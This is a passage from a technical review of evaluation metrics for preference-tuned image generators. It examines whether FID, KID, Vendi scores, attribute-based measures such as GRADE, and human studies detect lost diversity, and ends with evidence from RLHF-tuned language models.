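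Much of the 47-point rise in FID may come from a change in the look of every image rather than from lost variety. In the earlier example, where 30% of the variance lay within prompts, halving the within-prompt variance added at most 2.6% of the total variance to FID. Such a change in look shifts the mean, which can add far more. Publishing FID's mean and covariance terms separately would show how much each contributed, but Liu and colleagues give only the total.

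The results also give some evidence of how much a KL penalty protects diversity in practice, which the theory leaves open. With β = 0.001, the penalty prevented 17% of the DreamSim diversity loss that GRPO caused in the older model and 11% of the loss in the newer one (both with PickScore). At such a small β, the theoretical optimum would put nearly all the probability on a few top-scoring images per prompt. GRPO-KL kept more than half of the base model's DreamSim diversity, so training evidently stopped well short of that optimum.

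### CADS and the missing baseline

CADS increased DreamSim diversity, CLIP diversity and the Vendi score, yet its FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 8.3. Since FID has no sign, a reader could not tell from that number alone that the images had become more varied.

The score of 8.3 may not reflect a real change. The base model's FID is exactly zero and its recall exactly 1, with no spread in either, which implies that the researchers compared the base images with themselves. A second batch generated by the base model with new seeds would have had an FID above zero, as the unchanged face generator did in the earlier test (about 6 with 5,000 images). The smaller test used 40 images per prompt. If the larger one did too, it had 4,000 images for the older model and 8,000 for the newer one, so sampling error could account for much of the CADS scores.

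The same gap makes recall hard to interpret. Even a fresh batch from the base model would have a recall below 1, and how far below is unknown until it is computed. The CADS recall of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that CADS lost a third of the base model's variety, and its other three measures rose.

The missing baseline matters less for the tuned models, because sampling error of this size is too small to produce FIDs between 18 and 60.

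### Cases where FID ranks the models wrongly

GRPO-KL has the lowest FID of the tuned models in the first table, at 18.1, and DRIFT is in the middle, at 22.1. But DRIFT has 33% more DreamSim diversity and 40% more CLIP diversity than GRPO-KL, so the model with the best FID is not the one that lost the least diversity.

DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, which makes them a weaker check on its results. CLIP diversity is not a fully independent check either, because DreamSim is built partly from CLIP features. DRIFT scores only slightly higher than GRPO-KL on the two pooled measures, by 1% on recall and 3% on Vendi score. This may be because DRIFT's advantage is in the variety among images from the same prompt, where pooled measures are least sensitive, or because its images are less varied than the DreamSim score suggests. The published examples favour the first explanation, since DRIFT's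 animals differ in breed, pose and background while the other methods' images are repetitive, but the researchers chose those examples.

A comparison that leaves DRIFT out is more convincing. With HPSv2 as the reward, GARDO beat GRPO-KL on all four diversity measures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and still had the worse FID:

| Model | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi | Reward | FID to base |
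|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO | 0.527 | 0.160 | 0.41 | 60.7 | 0.80 | 20.2 |
| GRPO-KL | 0.483 | 0.140 | 0.39 | 55.5 | 0.65 | 16.8 |

The standard deviations of the two FIDs are 0.8 and 1.0, so the gap of 3.4 is unlikely to be noise.

The rewards in the table may partly explain these results. GARDO raised the reward further, so it probably changed the images more, and FID measures that change along with any loss of variety. DRIFT also reached a much higher reward than GRPO-KL. But reward isn't the full explanation. With PickScore, Nabla-GFlowNet reached a reward of 0.89, close to DRIFT's 0.94, but had a lower FID and much less DreamSim diversity. Two methods can evidently reach similar rewards by changing the images in different ways.

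Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from their averages that gains in reward and diversity do not always bring a model closer to the base model's distribution. Compared with the other tuning methods, DRIFT improved diversity by 35% on average across both models, but its FID was 2% to 4% worse on the older model and 5% to 9% better on the newer one.

### How well FID ranks the tuned models overall

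A rank correlation shows how far two measures agree on the order of the models. It is −1 if ordering the models from lowest to highest FID also orders them from highest to lowest diversity, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The published averages give the following values for the tuned models, excluding the base model and CADS.

| Model and reward | Tuned models | FID and DreamSim diversity | FID and CLIP diversity | FID and recall | FID and Vendi |
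|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 7 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 7 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 6 | −0.71 | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 6 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.49 |

All sixteen values are negative, so lower FIDs tend to go with more diversity. The relationship is weak on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fairly strong on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FID and DreamSim rank two tuned models in the same order of diversity in 27 of 42 pairs (64%) on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 25 of 30 pairs (83%) on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

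Six or seven models are too few for precise estimates. Even if FID had no connection with DreamSim diversity, a correlation of −0.43 or lower would occur about 18% of the time with seven models, and one of −0.83 or lower about 3% of the time with six. The models also aren't independent, because most are variants of GRPO. The published table may also contain a copying error, because DDPO and GRPO have identical values to four decimal places for both CLIP diversity and recall in the first row's setting.

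DRIFT's training on DreamSim does not explain the negative correlation between FID and DreamSim diversity. Without DRIFT, the four correlations become −0.49, −0.60, −0.70 and −1.00. In the last setting, ranking the five remaining models from lowest to highest FID gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest DreamSim diversity.

The difference between the two base models probably arises because the FIDs of the older model's tuned versions are closer together and noisier. With PickScore, they are within about 6 points of one another, with standard deviations of around 1. Those of the newer model's tuned versions are spread over 16 points, with standard deviations of around 0.5. FID can rank models that differ a lot, but a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of which model is more diverse.

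Liu and colleagues report neither KID nor CMMD, and neither metric appears in the main results of the other three studies discussed below. The evidence on these two metrics therefore still comes from the proofs and the tests with a known loss. Researchers could fill this gap with little work, because they can compute KID and CMMD on the images already generated for FID, and both metrics are usable with the smaller test's 1,600 images per model.

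### Steady quality scores during a collapse

Many developers do not compute FID and instead watch preference scores and the CLIP score, which rate one image at a time. Chen and colleagues tested what happens to those scores when a model loses variety across prompts. They call this loss preference mode collapse, where a tuned model converges on a narrow kind of high-scoring image, such as one glossy style or constant overexposure.

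They tuned FLUX.1 Dev with several methods, using HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward. To measure diversity they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts in four groups of 800. The prompts ask for variety explicitly. A face prompt, for example, combines one of three ages, six ethnicities and two genders with one of 40 features, such as arched eyebrows. Each group has its own score:

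- **Identity Divergence Score.** A face-recognition network turns each generated face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. A lower score means more varied faces.
- **Artistic Style Coverage.** The prompts name 27 styles of painting, such as Rococo and Pointillism. Each generated image retrieves the most similar real painting, as in the Image Retrieval Score described earlier, but with an encoder trained to compare styles. The score is the estimated number of different paintings retrieved, divided by the number that real paintings would retrieve.
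- **Spatial Dispersion Index.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws a box around each object, and the score is one minus the average overlap between the layouts of images for the same prompt.
- **Photographic Variance Score.** The prompts ask for different lighting and colour. The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

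Only the Spatial Dispersion Index compares images for the same prompt. The other three measure across-prompt diversity.

Some of these scores can rise because a model makes mistakes. The Photographic Variance Score does not measure whether the dark images came from prompts that asked for darkness. The Spatial Dispersion Index divides the overlap by the larger of the two object counts, so drawing the wrong number of objects can raise the score. If one image has three boats and another has five, with three of them in exactly the same places, the overlap is 3/5 and the pair counts as 40% dispersed. Two images with only the three boats in those places would score zero. Some of the tuned models drew the wrong number of objects.

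The table shows a selection of the results. For every column except identity similarity, higher is better.

| Model | Reward | PickScore | CLIP score | Identity similarity | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX (base) | none | 0.240 | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
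| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | HPS-v2.1 | 0.246 | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.236 | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its photographic variance, but its PickScore fell only from 0.240 to 0.239. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used several preference-based methods to raise the average PickScore of SDXL, another image model, from 0.222 to between 0.225 and 0.229. Two other quality scores, ImageReward and Q-Align, rose under Flow-GRPO, while an aesthetics score fell from 6.42 to 5.89. DanceGRPO and SRPO have the same PickScore, 0.241, but SRPO has almost twice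 the style coverage of DanceGRPO.

The CLIP score did fall when HPS-v2.1 was the only reward, from 0.315 to 0.283 under Flow-GRPO, because a model that ignores a request for Rococo or dim light matches its prompts less well. The loss of styles lowered the score only because the benchmark's prompts name them. If the prompt had been "a fox in the snow" and the model had stopped producing woodcuts, the remaining photographs would have matched the prompt just as well.

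The warning disappeared when the CLIP score was added to the reward. Flow-GRPO's CLIP score was then 0.317, slightly above the base model's, but style coverage was still down by 26%, photographic variance by 23% and layout dispersion by 10%. Only the variety of faces had recovered. Developers often add the CLIP score to the reward to stop a model from drifting away from its prompts. This seems to help, but a steady CLIP score is then poor evidence that the model has kept its diversity.

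Different kinds of diversity can also change in opposite directions, which a single diversity score would obscure. Adding CLIP to DanceGRPO's reward made the faces, layouts and lighting in its images more varied but further reduced its style coverage, from 0.130 to 0.108.

Chen and colleagues did not compute FID or KID. FID measured against the base model's images would probably have risen sharply for Flow-GRPO, because its images share a look across prompts and pooled metrics detect that kind of diversity loss best. It would be useful to test whether FID rises more for Flow-GRPO than for SRPO, which also changed the images but did not lose styles.

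### Tuning with little or no measured loss

SRPO and D²-Align both ended with more style coverage than the base model, so preference tuning does not always reduce diversity. It is less clear how much reward a model can gain without losing diversity. SRPO used HPS-v2.1 as its reward but finished with an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.296, below the base model's 0.310, so the tuning probably put little pressure on the model to lose diversity.

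Chen and colleagues' D²-Align is a better example. It shifts the prompt's vector in a learned direction before the reward model compares it with the image, which is meant to cancel the reward model's bias toward glossy pictures. D²-Align raised the HPS-v2.1 score to 0.343, a gain about two thirds as large as DanceGRPO's, and scored better than the base model on all four diversity measures. But the researchers tuned the generator for only 20 steps with D²-Align and for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The step counts are not directly comparable because the methods take very different kinds of steps, but the amount of training could still explain some of the difference.

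They partly addressed this by giving DanceGRPO the corrected reward and keeping its other settings. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and photographic variance from 0.259 to 0.437, both higher than in the base model. PickScore changed by 0.001, but the HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, so the model kept only about a fifth of its original gain in that score. A fairer comparison would stop ordinary DanceGRPO early, at an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.319, and measure its diversity there.

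### FID against photographs

Results are harder to interpret when the reference set is a collection of photographs. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to follow its prompts more closely. In each pair of images used for tuning, the "preferred" image came from the full prompt and the "rejected" one from the same prompt with 40% to 70% of its words removed at random, so the pairs involved no human choices.

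The DDSPO paper compares Diffusion-DPO and a related method, DSPO, with its own method, DDSPO, which compares predictions at each denoising step instead of finished images. It also adds a version of DSPO that uses DDSPO's step-by-step signal. It reports FID and the Inception Score on 30,000 images made from COCO captions. GenEval, in the second column, tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for.

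| Model | GenEval | FID to COCO photographs | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.425 | 13.1 | 36.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 18.0 | 36.6 |
| DSPO | 0.484 | 18.3 | 35.9 |
| DSPO with step-by-step signal | 0.498 | 17.1 | 37.5 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 16.4 | 38.1 |

FID got worse for every tuned model, and 30,000 images are enough for a stable estimate. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the training prompts, which came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion. These differ from COCO's plain descriptions of everyday photographs, so tuning on them could raise FID by making the images look less like snapshots, even if the images remained just as varied.

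The explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for everything in the table. All four tuned models used the same prompts and image pairs, yet their FIDs differ by up to 1.9 points. Those differences must come from the training methods or from chance. They might reflect diversity, image quality or style, and the results include no per-prompt measure that would help tell these apart.

The Inception Score doesn't settle the matter either. It rises when a classifier recognizes the images confidently and when the whole set covers many classes. Kim and colleagues see DDSPO's higher score as a sign of more distinct images. They may well be right, but even a model that produces only one image per class can get a perfect score.

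The researchers could separate the two explanations for the FID increase by training the base model on the preferred images alone, with the ordinary diffusion loss, as a control. If its FID were also about 17, the prompts would be the likely cause. Generating several images per caption from the base and tuned models would show directly whether variety had fallen.

### When FID and diversity improve together

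Jiang and colleagues report a case in which FID and diversity agree. They wanted to avoid the damage that Diffusion-DPO can do, which they illustrate with a small experiment on points in a plane. The base model generates points in eight separate clusters, and they label four as preferred and four as rejected. Ideally, tuning would remove the rejected clusters and keep the preferred ones with equal numbers of points, since nothing distinguishes one preferred cluster from another. With Diffusion-DPO, the clusters instead became unbalanced or collapsed during training, to a degree that depended on β. Ordinary training on the preferred points alone stayed stable and kept their clusters.

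Their remedy, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), keeps the base model and uses the tuned model only to steer it. At each denoising step, the prediction is

base + w · (tuned − base)

Setting w = 0 gives the base model, and w = 1 gives the tuned model. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them, so a lightly tuned model is enough. In the cluster experiment, w = 3 moved most points to the preferred clusters without a severe collapse, but very large values caused the same problems as Diffusion-DPO. A second version, cPGD, trains one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then steers using the difference between them.

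On SDXL, PGD's image had a higher PickScore than the base model's for 79% of the 424 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, compared with 72% for Diffusion-DPO. Jiang and colleagues report that PGD and cPGD also had lower FIDs to the base model and higher CLIP diversity than Diffusion-DPO.

The FIDs come from only 1,000 images per model, 40 for each of 25 prompts, so their covariance estimates have no spread in more than half of Inception's 2,048 dimensions. The researchers also used the same seeds for the base model and the others, which tends to favour whichever method stays closest to the base model image by image. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steering formula either, because they trained their models with an effective learning rate about a twentieth of the one used for the original Diffusion-DPO. The lower rate alone could reduce both the distance from the base model and the loss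 of variety.

If so, FID should work as a stand-in for diversity when models differ mainly in how far they have moved from the base model in one direction, as when a developer turns up w or trains for longer. The reward, the FID and the loss of diversity will then usually grow together, so FID will put the models in roughly the right order. GRPO and GRPO-KL fit this pattern in all four settings that Liu and colleagues tested, with GRPO-KL, the version with the penalty, staying closer to the base model and keeping more diversity. GARDO and DRIFT do not fit it, because they let the images change a great deal while rewarding differences between them. FID is therefore least reliable for comparing an ordinary tuned model with one trained to preserve diversity.

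## Human judgments of diversity

Agreement with human judgments makes a diversity metric more credible only if the people were judging diversity. In the datasets behind PickScore and HPSv2, raters compare images for one prompt and say which is better. Preference ratings like these don't measure diversity, because a rater who prefers the tuned model's image can't tell whether that model would produce nearly the same image from every other seed.

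A collapsed model can win almost every comparison. Suppose the base model makes ten different fox pictures equally often, and the tuned model always makes the best of the ten. Raters who compare one picture from each model would prefer the tuned model's picture 90% of the time and see two identical pictures the other 10%.

People can give different answers when asked about quality and diversity separately. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) reports that 32 participants preferred its method to an older one, Particle Guidance, 59% of the time for quality and 78% of the time for diversity.

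### A large test of realism

In most human tests of FID and related metrics, participants have judged realism. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), the largest such study at the time, collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on 41 generators trained on four datasets. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or from the training photographs, and said whether it was real. A generator's score was the share of its images that participants mistook for real.

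FID did not track this score, except on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked GANs above them. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 mostly fixed the mismatch. Replacing the FID formula with KID's left the rankings almost unchanged, so the encoder mattered much more than the formula.

Stein and colleagues say they tested realism, not diversity, so their result is not evidence that DINOv2 detects lost diversity better than Inception does. Another of their findings suggests that DINOv2 may not help much. They compared two versions of DiT, the ImageNet diffusion model, with guidance scales of 1.5 and 4. The version with stronger guidance makes more realistic but less varied images, much as a preference-tuned model might. It still had a very good DINOv2-based FID, and they conclude that this metric emphasizes realism more than diversity.

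Of the same two models, the strongly guided one had the higher pooled Vendi score with almost every encoder, but it scored consistently lower than the other model when the researchers computed the score separately for each class. They conclude that the pooled score mostly reflects differences between classes, while the per-class score reflects variety within them. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for DiT's high pooled Vendi score and low recall.

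### Asking people to compare sets

People have to see several images at once to judge diversity. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, first checked whether people can judge diversity reliably. They built sets of images in which they controlled what varied. For example, one set might contain roses in eight colours and another eight kinds of red flower. If the question is about colour, the roses are more diverse.

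When the researchers did not name the attribute, raters gave the intended answer for only 30% of comparisons between sets of four images and 27% between sets of eight. With four possible answers, this is close to guessing. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight. When raters also had to count the different colours, materials or styles in each set before answering, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

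The low scores show that "which set is more diverse?" is an ambiguous question when sets vary in different ways, not that people cannot recognise diversity. Roses in eight colours and eight kinds of red flower are both varied, and a rater who has not been told to judge by colour could reasonably choose either. The question should be much less ambiguous when one set is eight near copies of the same picture.

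In the main study, the researchers compared five image models on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as an apple and its colour. Five raters judged each comparison between two sets of eight images, and they agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Including pilot tests, 20 people made 24,591 judgments.

The researchers then compared Vendi scores with people's judgments, leaving out ties. The set with the higher score was the one people had called more diverse about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement did not differ significantly between the encoders, which included Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Agreement rose to about 80% in the quarter of cases where people had counted at least five more variations in one set than in the other.

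In these easier cases, encoders that use only the image predicted diversity best. Inception was as good as any of them, although it was the worst encoder at predicting realism. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that real models mostly lack diversity because they produce near copies, which Inception detects well. Inception did poorly on the sets built for the first test, where, for instance, the background changed but the animal stayed the same.

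Every encoder scored below 0.6 at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small gap between two models' Vendi scores is therefore weak evidence that people would see any difference.

Among tuned models, FID ranked 64% or 83% of pairs the same way as DreamSim diversity, depending on the base model. But DreamSim diversity is itself a proxy for human judgment. Given these results, it is probably a good proxy for detecting a 45% loss of diversity, and much less reliable for choosing between two tuned models with similar scores.

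### Human tests of FID and KID

*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing FID and KID against human judgments of diversity, in a small study with 29 participants. For each of 20 ImageNet classes, such as burritos, participants saw nine photographs and nine generated images from each of two models. They chose the model whose images better matched the diversity of the photographs. The researchers then correlated the majority choice for each class with which model scored better on each metric, using 1,000 images.

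| Metric | Correlation with the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Density | 0.70 |
| KID | 0.60 |
| LPIPS | 0.53 |
| FID | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.29 |

KID and FID agreed moderately well with human judgments, and better than the two metrics designed to measure diversity. But the comparison covers only 20 classes. If people chose each model about equally often, a correlation of 0.6 means agreement on 16 classes and 0.3 means agreement on 13, so KID agreed with people on three more classes than recall did. Density, which is meant to measure realism, ranked first among these metrics, possibly because participants partly judged how real the images looked.

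Lu and colleagues also made the test unusually favourable to FID and KID by computing every metric within a single class, which avoids the main weakness of pooled metrics. They chose classes in which, according to their own metric, one model kept putting the object in the same place. This choice partly explains that metric's correlation of 1.0.

None of these studies compared a base model with its own preference-tuned version, the comparison that matters most here. Raters in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues took 32 seconds per comparison on average. At that rate, five raters could each compare two such models on 200 prompts with only about nine hours of work between them.

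### General distances and particular kinds of variety

Measures such as DreamSim give each pair of images a single distance, regardless of which aspect a person wants to compare. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgments for *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. People saw three images and picked the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting or pose. Two people gave the same answer 67.5% of the time. DreamSim matched a person's answer 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

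The researchers deliberately chose images that differed in several ways at once, so these figures probably understate how well general distances work on ordinary sets. Their own metric, TPIPS, takes the name of the aspect as an input and reached about 65%. Its scores for some aspects are still affected by others. When comparing the number of objects, for example, it gave higher similarity scores to pictures of the same kind of object.

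*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota et al., 2026) reports a clear case in which a general diversity measure and human raters disagree. In its method, the user specifies what should vary, and a language model writes four different prompts to produce that variety. The paper compares this method with CADS, which increases variety in general. On the image model Qwen-Image, CADS had a higher Vendi score with DreamSim features (0.54 against 0.44 for T-DIG, on a scale from 0 to 1). But in 81% of comparisons, raters found the T-DIG images more varied in the requested way and at least as faithful to the prompt.

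CADS had no access to the request, so the comparison between the two methods is not fair, but it does show that a high score can come from variety the user did not ask for. *GeoDiv* (2026) reports a related pattern in pictures from different countries. The Vendi score correlated moderately with GeoDiv's measure of variety in the main object, but only weakly with variety in the background.

A metric can match human judgments much more closely when both concern the same narrow attribute. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), 25 people compared 22 pairs of group pictures and chose the picture in each pair whose faces looked less alike. The average similarity between faces, measured with a face-recognition network, had a correlation of 0.91 with their choices. Each pair contained one picture from an ordinary model and one from a model trained to draw distinct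 faces, so many of the choices may have been easy.

### GRADE

Since "diversity" is ambiguous without an attribute, several measures name one. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model writes prompts that mention an object but leave the attribute open, such as "a cookie in a bakery".
2. It also writes questions about the object ("What is the shape of the cookie?") and lists the possible answers.
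3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, answers the question for every image.
4. The score is the entropy of the answers, divided by its largest possible value.

If p is the share of images with a given answer and K is the number of possible answers, then

GRADE = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ K

The score is 0 if every image has the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Suppose the prompt is "a fox in the snow", the question is about the medium, and there are ten images from each model.

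| Labels for ten images | Photograph | Woodcut | Painting | Drawing | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Tuned model | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Base model, with the woodcut mislabelled as a drawing | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |

For the base model, the photographs contribute −0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.36, and each of the other three media contributes −0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.33. Dividing the total of 1.36 by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 0.68. The fall to 0.23 is easy to explain, unlike a change in FID, because a developer can see which answers disappeared.

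Ten images can illustrate diversity but are too few to measure it, since one wrong label changes the score by 0.1. Rassin and colleagues generate 100 images per prompt. They report one score for diversity within single prompts and another that pools six prompts about the same object. The pooled score is higher because it also includes differences between prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.53 for single prompts and 0.64 pooled, while FLUX.1-dev scored 0.32 and 0.47.

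GPT-4o's answers matched the majority of three human labellers on 90.2% of 1,000 images from 12 models, and on 92.8% of 1,800 pictures of cakes. This comparison validates the labels but does not test whether people looking at whole sets of images would rank the models as GRADE does.

Rassin and colleagues also compared FID and recall with a version of GRADE that measures how far the shares of the answers are from those in a set of training images. Its correlation was between 0 and 0.12 with FID and between −0.15 and −0.20 with recall. The negative correlations with recall show very weak agreement, because a larger distance means a worse match and a higher recall means a better one. Rassin and colleagues instead present them as a contrast between the measures.

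### Labelling errors and attributes nobody listed

A labelling error rate of 10% is acceptable for finding that nearly all cookies are round, but not for tracking a rare style. Suppose tuning reduces woodcuts from 5% of images to 0.1%, all other images are photographs, and these are the only two possible labels. The table shows the GRADE scores if the labelling model confuses the two at various rates.

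| Labelling errors | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.47 |

With perfect labels, the score falls by 96%, a far clearer signal than any pooled metric would give for the same loss. With a 10% error rate, it falls by only 19%, because most of the images labelled as woodcuts are photographs. Random errors are the worst case, though, because if a collapsed model makes the same picture every time, the labelling model will probably give it the same label every time, right or wrong.

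The other weakness is that the list of questions and answers may be incomplete. GPT-4o or the human labellers chose "none of the above" for 115 of the 1,000 images. The object was absent from the image in 92 of these cases, GPT-4o or a labeller had answered wrongly in 20, and the right answer was missing from the list in only 3. This suggests that few answers are missing, but it doesn't show whether any questions are. If the language model generates no question about the medium, for example, all the woodcuts could disappear without changing the score.

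DIM-CIM can go wrong in another way. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) built it from captions of COCO photographs. Its Does-It score measures which attributes appear when the prompt leaves them open, and its Can-It score measures whether they appear on request. For each attribute, such as "wooden" for a table, a vision-language model estimates the probability that it is present in each image. The attribute's balance S is its average probability minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S.

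If "wooden" averages 0.9 and "glass" 0.1, the values of S are 0.8 and −0.8, and the Does-It score is 0.2. But if every table is marble and marble is not a listed attribute, both probabilities might be 0.1. Both values of S would then be zero, and the score would be a perfect 1. GRADE would at least label those images "none of the above". Developers who use the Does-It score should also check that the listed attributes appear in the images.

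Teotia and colleagues chose VQAScore as their scoring method because earlier work had found that it matched human judgments of prompt fit better than the alternatives. Because those judgments concerned prompt fit, they support its use for measuring diversity only indirectly. The method does give sensible results for guidance, which is known to reduce diversity. As guidance rose from 2 to 7.5 on one model, the Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802 and the Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315.

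### Penalizing unwanted variety

GRADE rewards an even spread of answers even when the prompt calls for only one. DivBench, which Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Overcorrection*, treats some variety as a mistake. It has 60 prompts about people. Twenty, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open, and the other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", imply one or the other. The researchers generate 100 images for each prompt and have a vision-language model, LLaVA, label them. They then calculate

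- precision, the share of the labels found that are correct for the prompt, and
- recall, the share of the correct labels that the model produced.

A model that draws only male farmers has a recall of 0.5 for gender. A model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 0.5. These measures differ from the precision and recall based on spheres in feature space. Most models had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision, because it sometimes added variety that contradicted the prompt.

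This distinction is useful for preference tuning, which can remove both wanted and unwanted variety. However, DivBench makes it only for gender, with two categories, and race, with four. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are crude and that LLaVA is biased and makes errors. The formulas appear to count distinct labels. If so, a group that appears in one image out of 100 counts as much as one that appears in 50, and a single labelling error can add a group that appears in none of the images.

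Newer vision-language models may make better judges. Albuquerque and colleagues showed pairs of eight-image sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the attribute and asked it to count the variations. Gemini was more accurate than the human raters on the sets built for their first test. This approach needs no feature space, but someone still has to name the attribute.

### Does a loss matter if nobody can see it in a single image?

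A developer might argue, with some justification, that the lost variety does no harm if every picture from the tuned model looks better. A user who wants one good picture of a fox and gets it has lost nothing. The lost variety may also be available on request. Teotia and colleagues found that models which almost always drew wooden tables and passenger planes by default could still produce glass tables and military planes when the prompt named them.

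But Khanuja and colleagues note that image platforms typically show users four to eight pictures per prompt so that they can choose. They had raters score sets of four from 1 to 10 on how much the pictures varied in the way a user had requested. Sets from ordinary sampling averaged only 2.4 to 3.9, depending on the image model, though seeing a more varied set alongside may have lowered the raters' scores. Of the people who tried the system for requesting variations, 89% found asking for them more useful than accepting the default images. That figure is probably inflated, because they were paid participants rating a new tool, but it suggests that at least some people miss the variety.

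Scores for single images do not reflect differences in diversity. Google's image models Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 had the same average score for matching their prompts (0.959), but raters in Albuquerque and colleagues' study found Imagen 3 significantly more diverse. Preference scores can even favour uniformity. FLUX.2 [klein], a fast image model, makes nearly identical pictures for the same prompt, and these score very highly on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2. When Khanuja and colleagues made the pictures more varied, the score fell by 10%.

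Asking for the missing variety only partly solves the problem, because the user has to know what is missing and the model has to follow the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings by default but had trouble doing so when Teotia and colleagues asked for closed wings.

Diversity loss also does some harm to people who never see a set of pictures. In the earlier example, a group's share of the doctors fell from 5% to 0.1%. If 1,000 users each ask for one picture of a doctor, about 50 would have seen a doctor from that group before the drop, and about one would now. Each picture can still look good, and no user can notice the change from a single picture.

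## Evidence from language models

Generating text takes little compute, so researchers have sampled many answers to each of hundreds of prompts and measured within-prompt and across-prompt diversity separately on the same language models. For some tasks they can also check automatically whether an answer is correct, which helps them tell whether diversity fell because the model gives a narrower range of correct answers or because it makes fewer mistakes. Few image studies have measured the two kinds of diversity separately or distinguished lost variety from fewer mistakes.

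### Sixteen summaries per post

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) studies LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The model first learned to imitate reference summaries (supervised fine-tuning). It was then tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model and a KL penalty. The paper compares the model before and after RLHF, which isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning.

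They used three measures of diversity:

- The n-gram measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of texts, with a correction for length.
- The embedding measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between the texts' vectors, much like CLIP diversity for images.
- The inference-based measure uses a network that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

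To measure within-prompt diversity, they generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, scored each group of 16 and averaged the scores. To measure across-prompt diversity, they took one summary of each post and scored all 500 together.

Preference tuning greatly reduced within-prompt diversity on the n-gram and embedding measures. Across prompts, the same two measures fell only slightly. The inference-based measure did not change meaningfully within or across prompts. The across-prompt scores stayed high because the summaries were of different posts. A researcher with only one summary per post would have seen little sign of the large within-prompt loss. This pattern matches the earlier calculations for pooled averages, although Kirk and colleagues did not compute a text version of FID or KID.

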